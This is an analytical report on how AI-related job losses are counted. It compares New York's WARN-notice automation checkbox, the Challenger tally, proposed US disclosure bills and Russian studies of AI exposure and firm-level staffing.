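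The layoff notices that employers send to the employment service may be more useful than the totals Rostrud draws from them. Under the employment law in force until 2024, an employer had to give each affected worker's post, occupation, required qualifications and pay, but did not have to explain why it was cutting the post. If employers still supply these details, the employment service could see, for example, that firms were planning to lay off unusually many bookkeepers, which Rosstat's sector tables cannot show. It would then have to ask those firms whether AI was the reason.

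## What happened when other countries tried to count AI layoffs

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers planning large layoffs whether automation contributed to them. In the first year, none said yes. In 2025, a private firm that tracks job-cut announcements across the United States attributed more than 50,000 cuts to AI. Both counts depend on the reasons employers choose to give.

### New York's checkbox

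American employers planning a large layoff must give advance notice under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. New York has a stricter version for private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). The notices resemble those that Russian employers send to the employment service before reducing staff.

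In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information through these notices. In March the department added a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that answer yes tick a box, and the department asks them to name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

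Nearly a year later, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. None gave AI as the reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* A National Law Review article of 18 May 2026 still put the count at zero. Giella (2026) reported the same result in Newsweek on 3 December, in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but for "the year since" the change, so it may not include later notices.

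None of the 162 employers said that any technology had contributed to a layoff. That is hard to believe, because the question covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills as well as language models.

The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). They may still have answered truthfully, since a bank can use AI in its research department and close an office because the lease is too expensive. Employers gave reasons such as economic circumstances, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business and relocation. Economic circumstances could include AI, since a firm may replace clerks with software to save money.

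Employers may also be unsure what the state wants. National Law Review points out that legislators never added the question to the WARN statute, so an employer may doubt that it has to answer. The state has not made clear what counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether AI must be the only reason for a layoff. The word "contributed" suggests that a partial cause is enough, but a cautious employer could read it differently. Even lawyers have described the change inconsistently. Gutstein and Uddin's title says New York amended the WARN Act, while the later article says the text of the law stayed the same.

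Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Two months before the question appeared, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had already identified employers' reluctance to admit AI's role as an obstacle.

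Two more states have since passed disclosure rules. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), it requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties.

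The California law takes effect in July 2027. The statute itself requires the disclosure, so employers there will have less reason than those in New York to treat it as optional. Giella reports that the state's Employment Development Department will also have to publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. That summary would be close to the series Vostretsov wants from Rosstat, although it would cover only layoffs large enough to require a notice.

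### A tally of announcements

The best-known American figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by reason. Its researchers use sources such as public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. The firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

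Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and 71,825 from 2023 through 2025. Analytics Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Overtakes Economic Factors in US Layoff Wave* (2026) gives 12,742 for 2024, which leaves 4,247 for 2023. The table below takes its totals for all job cuts from CME Group, an exchange operator that summarises economic releases, and from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), Challenger's release for November.

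| Year | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 686,860 by the end of November | About 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| 2026, to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The jump in AI's share between 2025 and 2026 looks larger than it was because the 2025 total included an unusually large number of government cuts. Challenger attributed 314,729 of that year's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, or its knock-on effects. Without them, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6%, and even from that level it more than tripled in 2026.

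The monthly figures are much less steady. Employers cited AI for 142 cuts in December 2025. In May 2026 they cited it for 38,579, which was 40% of that month's cuts and the highest monthly figure on record, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May. The figure fell to 14,029 in June and to 1,265 in October, or 3% of announced cuts. In November it rose to 20,992, or 28%.

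The figures swung between May and November because they record announcements of job cuts, not AI adoption, and one large company can announce thousands of cuts in a day. A single month's share is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is displacing people, though the growth over several years is harder to dismiss.

In May, technology companies were the main ones citing AI for job cuts. In November, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer products makers and insurers were citing it too, and linking it to long-term plans for how they organise work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record, according to Blumenfeld.

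Part of the growth since 2023 probably comes from a change in how companies describe their cuts. In the first half of 2025, Challenger recorded 20,000 cuts for technology-related reasons such as automation, but employers had explicitly blamed AI for only 75 of them. In the second half they blamed AI for about 54,800. Companies can't have gone from barely using AI to replacing tens of thousands of people with it in six months. Challenger told CFO Dive in mid-2025 that companies were using the term "technological update" more often, and suspected that it covered some AI cuts. Challenger also said some companies avoided mentioning AI because they "don't want press on it".

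The tally also seems to allow only one reason per cut. The categories that CFO Dive lists for the first half of 2025 add up to about 98% of all announced cuts, which would be unlikely if the same cut often appeared in two categories. If an insurer loses customers and automates its claims department, all its cuts may be counted under "market and economic conditions" or all under AI, depending on how it words the press release.

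A job cut attributed to AI may not involve work that AI can do. According to CME Group (2026), Challenger said of the April 2026 figures that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them. A software company might dismiss 200 salespeople to pay for computing power, even though no model can do their work. These dismissals probably count as AI-caused under the broad definition, since the company would have kept the salespeople if it had not adopted AI. But a ministry planning retraining would be wrong to conclude that AI had made selling software obsolete.

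Announced cuts are also not completed dismissals. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the monthly report partly because it does not separate cuts by when they will happen. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Over four years, a company could make much of such a cut through attrition.

News reports can easily omit these qualifications. On 3 December a Russian business news agency reported the Challenger figures under a headline saying that Americans had lost more than 200,000 jobs because of the adoption of AI (ПРАЙМ's *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026)). The underlying figure, 214,218, is the number of planned cuts since 2023 for which AI was the recorded reason.

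### Why the counts differ

| | New York's notices | Challenger's tally |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reason | A form filed with the state | Public statements and filings |
| Coverage | Large layoffs in one state | Announced cuts across the US |
| Period compared | March 2025 to early 2026 | January to December 2025 |
| Workers or planned cuts | Almost 28,300 | 1,206,374 |
| Attributed to AI | 0 | 54,836 |

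If New York employers had cited AI as often as employers did nationally in 2025, they would have cited it for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers. This comparison is rough because a few large announcements make up much of the Challenger total, and a group of 162 employers could by chance include none of the companies that made them. But chance is a less convincing explanation given that the New York question also covers every older form of automation.

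Employers' reasons for citing AI differ by setting. Ticking New York's box brings an employer no benefit and prompts a follow-up question about which technology it used. It also creates an official record that journalists, unions and dismissed workers' lawyers could use. Leaving the box empty is safer, especially if the employer can tell itself that the real reason was cost.

The legal risk could grow under a bill before New York's legislature in 2026, the automation displacement protection act. It would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice before a "technological displacement", defined as the loss of posts, or of at least a quarter of total working time, within 12 months, with AI or other automation as a substantial cause. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition period with continued pay or retraining. Employers that broke the rules could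 lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, according to National Law Review.

The bill would protect workers, but it would also make it much more expensive for employers to admit that AI caused layoffs. An employer that instead attributed 60 job losses to falling demand would owe none of the transition pay. The proposed Russian ban on dismissals over AI would create the same problem.

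A company that tells investors it is cutting staff because software can do the work may look well managed, whereas citing falling sales would admit a problem. This gives companies an incentive for AI washing, or exaggerating AI's role in layoffs. The same company may still want to avoid a reputation for replacing people with machines.

In 2024, the delivery company United Parcel Service gave conflicting accounts of AI's role in its layoffs. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. For example, she said, salespeople could now write proposals without consulting pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had drawn no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs (Fortune (2024)). A researcher could count these layoffs as AI-related or not, depending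 on which statement they used.

Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* describes a similar case at the software company HubSpot. Its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, told employees that the dismissal of about 660 people was "not driven by AI-related efficiencies", but also said that the company's new focus on AI required it to move faster. Both statements can be true if HubSpot reorganised around AI and dismissed people who no longer fitted the plan. The cuts might then count as AI-caused even though no software had taken over the work.

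### Are the stated reasons true?

Testing for AI washing would require evidence from inside the company or from its later behaviour. An investigator could check whether the AI system was running before the cut, whether it handled the tasks of those who left, and whether the company soon readvertised their posts. Challenger's tally includes no such checks. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the tally reflects what employers said, without independently measuring the cause of each cut.

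That article quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, who rejected the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse and said, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her remark is a reasonable answer to the most dramatic claims, but it does not show that employers are lying. The 112,713 cuts attributed to AI in the first seven months of 2026 would be hard to detect in a labour market of well over 100 million people even if AI caused all of them. The headline's claim that "the labor data isn't buying it" therefore goes further than the evidence.

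An employer can also sincerely attribute layoffs to AI but be wrong about what AI can do. Klarna, a payments company, slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far, CFO Dive reported, citing Bloomberg. The company may have believed that AI could do the work when it made the cuts. A count based on employers' stated reasons would include those cuts, with no obvious way to subtract any jobs the company later restored.

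AI washing inflates Challenger's figures, while employers' reluctance to mention AI and cuts they never announce lower them. A small firm that quietly dismisses three bookkeepers, for example, will probably not be counted. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. The New York count is distorted mainly by employers not disclosing AI's role, so its zero reflects their reluctance to tick the box more than AI's effect on jobs.

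### A proposed national count

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies nationwide to report AI-related job impacts to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Secretary would act through the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who heads the federal agency that compiles employment figures. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to issue rules on which private companies must report, taking account of factors such as their workforce, revenue and industry.

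Each employer would report how many people it had laid off, how many it had hired, how many it was retraining, and how many recently occupied posts it had decided not to fill. It would count only changes "substantially due" to AI. For layoffs and unfilled posts, AI must have replaced or automated the functions of the job, so the software company that dismissed salespeople to pay for computing power would not have to report those dismissals.

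Suppose an insurer automates most of its claims handling. In one quarter it dismisses 40 clerks, leaves 25 posts unfilled after resignations, hires 10 people to check the system's decisions and retrains 15. The insurer would report all four numbers. A count of dismissals alone, such as the one Vostretsov requested, would include only the 40, while the full report would show that the insurer had removed 65 posts and created 10.

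The Department of Labor would publish the results and the underlying data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website within 60 days of the quarter's end. It could collect the answers through an existing survey, which would spare employers another form. But the bill requires companies to give only their industry codes and leaves any further detail to the Secretary. Unless the Secretary also asked for occupations, the figures, like Rosstat's sector tables, would not show which occupations were affected.

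The bill also leaves "substantially" undefined and sets no penalty for a false return. It would at least make clear that companies must answer, which New York has not done, but the Department of Labor would still depend on their judgement and honesty.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the senators introduced it. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still listed the proposal among bills in Congress on 3 December. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

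New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when both houses passed a bill that would require annual reports on AI's effects from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would also cover publicly traded corporations doing business in the state. Under the bill, called the AI Labor Information Act, employers would report the number of workers displaced by AI, hours cut or added, jobs created and posts they chose not to refill. The state would publish an annual analysis by sector, region and business size (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

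The governor had not signed the bill by early September, when the local news site Fingerlakes1.com published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). If the bill becomes law, it would cover many more employers than the WARN checkbox does, and they would have to report even in a year with no mass layoffs.

### The people nobody hired

Attrition can shrink whole industries without producing any dismissals to count. In the United States, employment in the main white-collar industries, including finance and insurance, information, and professional services, has fallen since late 2022 after growing steadily in the 2010s, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a February summary from a labour-market research organisation. These industries have kept growing economically, so a lack of business is not an obvious explanation.

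If a bank loses 1,000 staff to retirement and other jobs in a year and hires 600, it ends the year with 400 fewer employees without laying anyone off. Neither New York's notices nor the count Vostretsov requested would include those 400 lost jobs, even if AI was the reason the bank hired so few people.

AI probably did not start the American decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022 and few companies could have replaced office workers with language models by then. The summary points to firms correcting excessive pandemic hiring, streamlining their operations, and automating work, including with AI.

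These causes are hard to separate. A firm that hired too many analysts in 2021 and automated some of their work in 2025 may leave a post empty for both reasons. White-collar job growth could also have slowed for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

The Senate bill would count some attrition of the kind SuperJob described in Russia, but only for posts that someone held in the previous quarter. If an accounting firm wins enough new clients to need 30 more juniors but buys software instead, it has no dismissals or vacated posts to report.

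## What Russian studies say about AI and jobs

Nobody in Russia has counted dismissals caused by AI. Researchers have instead estimated how much of the country's work AI could do, compared staffing at firms that do and don't use AI, and asked employers about their plans. The estimates of what AI could do attract the most attention and range from under 1% of workers to more than half.

### How much work AI could do

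In November 2026 the state bank Sberbank and the Labour Ministry's Labour Research Institute estimated that AI would affect 51% of Russian workers and could fully replace 13%, according to Kommersant's *ИИ сэкономит зарплату* (2026). Their researchers extracted 45,500 typical tasks from 19 million job advertisements covering 436 occupations.

The researchers sorted tasks by how AI would affect them. They classed tasks that follow set rules as automatable, meaning AI could do them without a person. They classed tasks that require decisions as augmentable, meaning a person would get more done by using AI. They counted physical tasks as unaffected.

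On this basis they judged 39 occupations replaceable. In total, 9.4 million people work in them, including salespeople, accountants and executive assistants. Another 27.9 million people, such as managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, would have to reorganise their work around AI. AI would not affect the remaining 36.3 million, who include drivers, security guards and labourers.

"Fully replaceable" seems too strong a description of the 9.4 million. A single kind of task makes up more than 90% of the work in only one occupation in ten. The researchers give the salesperson as an example of a mixed job. AI can take over the till and the stock records and help advise customers, but it does not put goods on shelves. A shop that automated its tills would probably need fewer salespeople, but it would still need some.

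The Sberbank study also estimated that employers could save 27% of the national wage bill, or about 25 trillion roubles a year, according to Meduza's *AI could replace 13% of Russian workers, according to Sberbank study* (2026). Jobs paying 62,000 to 75,000 roubles a month were the easiest to automate. Part of the saving comes from making managers more productive, so the estimate does not mean that 27% of jobs would disappear.

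Sberbank develops its own AI models and gains if employers expect large savings from them. But a second study the bank presented the same week was more cautious. Its analysts examined more than 10,000 tasks in 16 groups of occupations and found that office staff could hand 57.2% of their working time to AI, according to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ можно делегировать 57,2% совокупного рабочего времени офисных сотрудников* (2026). In their base scenario, they expected AI to save only 14.9% of that time by 2035, because running a model costs money and somebody has to check its output.

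The other two scenarios were 2.2% and 35.6%, so the highest is about 16 times the lowest. Sberbank expects companies to use the saved time for harder problems, new products and better customer service. An employer could also use a 14.9% time saving to employ six clerks instead of seven.

Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2026), a labour economist at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* ("Risks of artificial intelligence adoption for employment in Russia"). He used scores that researchers had produced for the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. An occupation scores 0 if only people can do the work and 1 if AI can do all of it. To produce the scores, the researchers started from about 30,000 tasks in Poland's classification of occupations and asked more than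 1,600 workers how far AI could do the tasks in their jobs. They put the same questions to experts, then used two AI models to reconcile the answers.

Kapeliushnikov matched these scores to the jobs people reported in Rosstat's labour force survey. The average score was 0.30, which he takes to mean, roughly, that AI can do about a third of the tasks in the Russian economy. He also sorted jobs into six levels of exposure. Only 0.8% of workers were at the highest level, where full automation is a realistic threat, and 12% were in the top two. His widely quoted figure of 31.3% with "significant" exposure covers the top four levels, the largest of which is labelled "low".

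Among office clerks, 74.6% were in the top two levels, but clerks made up less than 3% of the workforce. The share in those levels was 16.8% among women and 7.4% among men, and it was twice as high among people in their twenties as among those in their fifties. At the round table, Eleonora Kavshar had singled out older workers. They may well find retraining harder, but on these figures AI is less likely to affect their jobs.

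His survey data were from 2019. He notes that independent researchers have had no access to Rosstat's detailed occupational figures since the early 2020s. He checked the broad occupational groups for 2025 and found that the average score had risen only to about 0.34. Some of the gaps in knowledge about AI and jobs in Russia therefore exist because Rosstat does not release detailed data, regardless of what employers may be hiding.

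Kapeliushnikov calls fears of very high technological unemployment "unfounded alarmism". He treats his estimates as an upper limit, because cost, regulation and practical difficulties slow the adoption of any technology. But that limit applies only to AI as it was in 2025, when the scores were made, and AI has improved a great deal since. He accepts that further progress could make the effects far more dramatic, which makes "unfounded" hard to defend for anything beyond the next few years.

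Kapeliushnikov's 12% is about 9 million people, almost the same number that Sberbank and the institute called replaceable. Both studies also rank finance as the most exposed sector, followed by information technology and professional services, and agriculture as the least exposed.

Kapeliushnikov and the Sberbank study differ on which workers are in the group of 9 million and what will happen to them. About two thirds of the workers Kapeliushnikov classes as highly exposed to AI are highly qualified professionals, such as IT and business specialists, and hardly any are sales or service workers. He expects employers to rearrange the tasks within these jobs and keep the workers. The Sberbank study includes salespeople among the workers AI could replace.

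### The figure of 7.5%

Six months earlier, in May, the same Labour Research Institute had given the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, a different figure, saying that about 7.5% of Russian workers could soon lose their jobs to AI. Valery Vyzhutovich (2026) described the research in *ИИ готовит почву для увольнений* ("AI prepares the ground for dismissals"), a column in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

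The institute surveyed several thousand companies that already used AI, which make up about 5% to 6% of Russian firms. It estimated their employees' critical risk of replacement at 82% for clerks, 58% for managers and 37% for unskilled workers. It then estimated potential unemployment from AI nationwide and in each region.

The state institute declined to say how many people 7.5% represented, explaining that it did not want to spread panic. With 74.8 million people in work, 7.5% is about 5.6 million. The institute's refusal contrasts with Vostretsov and Kuzmina's call for the state to publish figures on AI and jobs.

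Companies that adopted AI early probably had more work that suited it, so their experience may not apply to the other 94% or 95%. The institute gave machine operators a 57% risk, while Kapeliushnikov's scores put none of them in his top two levels. The firms may have been thinking of factory automation as well as language models.

The regional figures vary little, from 7% in Chechnya to 8.06% in the Amur region, with Moscow at 7.87%, though Moscow firms surely use far more AI than Chechen ones. The institute probably worked from the mix of occupations in each region, in which case the figures do not reflect how much AI local employers use.

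### Estimates that are not independent

At the round table, Kuzmina put the share of jobs fully replaced at about 1% and the share of employees partly affected at about 30%. Kapeliushnikov's figures are very close, at 0.8% and 31.3%.

She also listed reasons why Russian companies had not adopted AI. According to Infox.ru, a news site relaying Interfax, she said that 51% saw no need for it, 30% thought it too expensive and 14% lacked qualified staff. An HSE survey of companies had found the same three percentages. She was probably quoting this research, so her figures should not count as separate confirmation of it or as a union estimate based on members' experience.

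In June, deputy prime minister Tatyana Golikova said that the economy would need 10% fewer workers if employers realised 30% of current technology's potential. The Labour Ministry and Sberbank made the calculation together, according to Ferra.ru's *В России оценили влияние новых технологий на потребность в кадрах* (2026).

Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, gave a range of 10% to 22% at the same St Petersburg economic forum, where he presented another joint study with the ministry. The researchers used AI to analyse 22 million vacancies and identify 13,500 skills, the regional newspaper Pravda Severa (2026) reported. Vedyakhin said AI would affect 60% to 70% of the skills in every occupation, but that this did not mean any occupation would disappear.

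In October the Presidential Academy, a state university that trains officials, also forecast that AI would reduce demand for labour by 10%. Its researchers modelled 19 sectors and estimated that Russia would need 76.7 million workers in 2035 without mass adoption of AI and 69 million with it, according to *Массовое внедрение ИИ может сократить дефицит кадров в России к 2035 году* (Кондратьева, 2026). They assumed AI's current level of development and drew partly on Labour Ministry data, according to Kommersant's *К 2035 году массовое внедрение ИИ снизит спрос на труд на 10%* (2026). The agreement on 10% is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three studies were unconnected.

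The Academy forecasts that, with AI, employers will want 69 million workers in 2035, which is 5.8 million below present employment. This does not imply 7.7 million dismissals. Employers could reach 69 million without dismissing anyone if enough people retire by then without younger workers to replace them, but millions of people would be looking for work if the workforce stays the same size. Population figures would be needed to judge which outcome is more likely.

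### Why the numbers differ

The table converts each estimate into people, using total employment of 74.8 million where the researchers gave only a percentage.

| Estimate | Share | People | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank and the institute, November 2026 | 13% replaceable | 9.4 million | Jobs that AI could do, judging by tasks in vacancies |
| The same study | 51% affected | 37.3 million | The replaceable jobs plus those that AI would change |
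| Labour Research Institute, May 2026 | 7.5% at risk | 5.6 million | Possible unemployment, based on firms already using AI |
| Kapeliushnikov | 0.8% with very high exposure | 0.6 million | Jobs that 2025's AI might fully automate |
| Kapeliushnikov | 12% with high exposure | 9.0 million | Jobs with many tasks that 2025's AI could do |
| Presidential Academy | 10% fewer needed | 7.7 million | Lower demand for workers in 2035 |

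An accountant at a furniture factory might spend most of the week matching invoices and the rest dealing with suppliers. Sberbank and the institute would count this accountant as replaceable. Kapeliushnikov would probably put the job in his high group but expect it to survive with different duties. The institute's May survey would have collected information from the factory only if the factory already used AI. In the Academy's forecast for 2035, the accountant might be among the workers employers will not need, or might have retired.

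All of these estimates could be right about the accountant even if the accountant still has the same job. The researchers did not need to know whether the factory had dismissed anyone.

Using a different measure, Andrey Zubarev, Olga Bekirova and Deni Sugaipov of the Gaidar Institute, an economic research organisation in Moscow, identified about 50 occupations that face both older forms of automation and AI. These include translators, journalists, designers, marketers and app developers (Gaidar Institute's *The impact of artificial intelligence and automation*). A list of occupations doesn't show how many people are at risk, because occupations differ in size. Russia has far fewer translators than accountants, for example.

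### What happened at firms that adopted AI

The best Russian evidence on actual staffing comes from Larisa Smirnykh, a professor at HSE. She used surveys of nearly 1,800 companies in 2022 and 2023, covering mining, manufacturing, construction, transport and communications, trade and catering, finance, and business services. About 29% of the companies had adopted AI, according to HSE's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*.

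On average, adopting AI reduced a company's staff by 0.79 percentage points compared with the previous year. The effect depended on size.

| Company size | Effect on staff numbers | For a company of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 100 employees | −1.26 points | About 1 fewer in 80 |
| Medium | +2.96 points | About 6 more in 200 |
| Large, over 250 employees | −2.08 points | About 21 fewer in 1,000 |

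A simple comparison of firms with and without AI could not have established this, because companies choose whether to adopt it. A factory losing orders may buy AI to cut costs but would have shrunk anyway, so the comparison would overstate the job losses AI causes. It would understate them if a retailer with growing sales had money for AI and was also hiring.

In *Искусственный интеллект на предприятиях России* ("Artificial intelligence in Russian enterprises"), Smirnykh (2025) therefore used econometric methods that treat adoption as endogenous, meaning that it may depend on the same circumstances as staffing. Such methods usually rely on an outside factor that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but does not otherwise affect how many people it employs. A researcher might use the quality of local internet connections, for example. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation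 in adoption that factor explains, and then considers only the differences in staffing that follow from the explained part.

The result depends on the outside factor, fast internet, affecting growth only through AI. If fast internet also helps companies win customers, some of the growth attributed to AI would come from the internet itself. Smirnykh's estimates are still better evidence than a raw comparison, and the data represent firms across the country.

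Smirnykh attributes the pattern to the different circumstances of each group of companies. Large companies, often in manufacturing, were restructuring and reducing their staff. Small companies worked mostly in trade, finance and business services, where wages made up 59% of costs, so they had a strong reason to save on labour. Medium-sized companies tended to be financially stable and have skilled staff, and they used AI while expanding. She regards the losses as part of an adjustment period and thinks employment could recover later, though two years of data are too few to tell.

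They are also early years for language models, so much of the AI in the survey was probably older technology, such as image recognition on production lines or demand forecasting. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company gives its accounts department a 2026 model. Russia was also at war and under new sanctions, which may not have affected companies with and without AI equally.

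Estimates of the share of firms using AI also differ widely. Smirnykh's survey found 29% in 2023, while the Labour Research Institute put it at 5% to 6% in 2026. AI use can hardly have fallen that much, so the researchers must have covered different kinds of firms or defined AI differently.

That difference greatly changes the estimated effect. The organisations in Rosstat's staffing figures employ 33 million people. If 29% of them work for AI-using firms, a 0.79-point reduction would be about 76,000 jobs in a year. If only 5.5% do, it would be about 14,000. These estimates are very rough because large firms employ more people and probably use AI more often, but they suggest an effect of tens of thousands of jobs a year at the time of the survey, when the exposure studies were describing millions.

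Researchers at the Gaidar Institute studied wages using data from a long-running household survey for 2011 to 2024. They found that wages grew more slowly, or fell, in occupations with a high potential for older forms of automation. This effect was clear outside Moscow and St Petersburg. They found no statistically detectable effect of AI on wages.

In its summary, the institute concludes from this that AI has not yet displaced workers on a mass scale. That is probably true, but the wage data are weak evidence for it. The researchers had few observations, and their data end in 2024, when many Russian companies were only starting to use AI. Employers can also dismiss people without cutting the pay of those who stay. The finding on automation suggests that counting dismissals alone would miss workers who keep their jobs but earn less because of automation.

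### What employers and recruiters report

SuperJob reported no AI dismissals in August but said firms were leaving posts unfilled instead. That fits Smirnykh's results, because a company that does not replace people who leave ends up with fewer staff. SuperJob also said that Russian companies and workers were sceptical of AI, and that people in various occupations expected less from it in their own field than a year earlier.

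Izvestia reported in June that a quarter of companies intended to cut staff before the end of 2026 and linked the cuts to AI and rising costs. Milana Gadzhieva (2026), in *Поднять отставки*, put the planned reduction at 10%. If these companies are of average size and each cuts 10% of its staff, the total would be 2.5% of all staff, or about 825,000 people in the organisations that Rosstat covers. Those organisations recorded 107,600 staff reductions in 2025. Either many companies will not carry out their plans, or most of the posts will go in other ways, such as attrition or termination by mutual agreement.

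The Izvestia report does not show how much of this is due to AI, since rising costs may themselves lead a company to replace staff with software. Three weeks later, Vyzhutovich wrote that surveys showed that no Russian companies were planning mass dismissals because of AI. Both reports can be accurate if companies plan to cut staff but do not regard AI as the main cause.

Vyzhutovich also described companies that want to expand without hiring many more people, and reported that 63% of employers prioritize raising productivity over adding staff. Marketing, advertising and public relations had 27.2 CVs for every vacancy, and IT had 20.7. These figures support SuperJob's point that AI has made it harder for juniors to find work, particularly in IT, but a weak economy would also leave more people competing for each job.

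Another survey, by the OECD, included no Russian employers, though Russian readers could easily have taken it as evidence about their own country. The OECD questioned more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 of its member countries, and Russia is not a member. Kommersant reported the results on 1 December under the headline *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to dismissals"), with a line below it saying that more than 70% of employers did not expect to cut staff. According to the article (Kommersant, 2026), 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it.

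Among employers that did not use AI, 12% had cut staff, almost the same share as among employers that did use it. This suggests AI was not causing widespread cuts, but the comparison has the weakness that Smirnykh tried to correct. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, and their growth could hide the jobs it removed.

Among employers that had reduced staff because of AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both. Hiring freezes were more common, but 59% of these employers had dismissed somebody. Nearly half also said that junior employees had suffered more than experienced ones. If Russian companies behave similarly, SuperJob is right about the unfilled posts and the juniors, but wrong that there are no dismissals.

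### How the labour shortage affects the evidence

Russia's unemployment rate was about 2.2% to 2.3%, a record low, when the Gaidar Institute published its summary in April 2026. The researchers said that employers were short of workers and that technology was supplementing labour more than replacing it. AI cannot have put millions of Russians out of work while unemployment was that low.

However, the unemployment rate is too coarse to reveal a smaller effect. Suppose AI caused 50,000 dismissals a year and each person took three months to find a new job. About 12,500 of them would be unemployed at any time, which would raise the rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, so the figure Rosstat publishes could stay the same.

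The shortage also reduces the number of dismissals caused by AI, because a company that cannot find enough sales staff may move a redundant clerk into sales. When a clerk does have to leave, the shortage makes an agreement of the parties easier to reach, so the dismissal is less likely to be noticed.

By mid-2026 that protection was weakening. Anastasia Manuilova (2026), who edits Kommersant's careers pages, wrote in *Эксперты учатся ИИать* that the slowing economy and reduced hiring had made the shortage old news, and that discussions of the labour market had turned to AI instead. SuperJob thought the memory of 2024 was holding employers back from dismissals, but that memory will also fade with each year of easier hiring. Smirnykh's data, from 2022 and 2023, and the Gaidar Institute's, which end in 2024, both come from a market in which employers had unusually good reasons to keep staff.

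### Could the dismissals be hidden?

Vostretsov claims that employers are dismissing people because of AI and recording the dismissals as something else. The exposure estimates and forecasts cannot show whether either claim is true. Sberbank and the Labour Research Institute, for example, derived their 51% figure from job advertisements, so the number of concealed dismissals would not have affected it.

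Smirnykh's results for large and small companies give the first claim some support, but her results for medium-sized companies are evidence against it as a general claim. She measured changes in total staff, so a company that dismissed 20 people would look the same in her data as one that left 20 posts empty. Her study does not cover how departures were recorded. SuperJob's statement directly contradicts the second claim, but employers would be unlikely to tell a recruiter about forced resignations.

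Ordinary staff turnover is a stronger reason for doubt. In the fourth quarter of 2025, about 7% of staff at the organisations in Rosstat's figures left their jobs. At that rate, a large company could make the reduction that Smirnykh found, about 21 people in 1,000, by not replacing anyone who left for a month, or by leaving one vacancy in 14 unfilled over a year. Few employers would need to pressure people into resigning to make cuts of that size.

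But turnover varies within a company. A supermarket chain may lose a third of its cashiers every year while its lawyers stay for a decade. If AI can do half the legal department's work, the chain would have to wait a long time for enough lawyers to leave, so it might offer them termination agreements or hint that they should resign. Hidden dismissals are therefore most likely in occupations where AI can do much of the work and people seldom quit. The accountants, lawyers and mid-level specialists whom Vostretsov named in December may fit that description, but the Russian studies do not compare turnover in those occupations at firms with and without AI.

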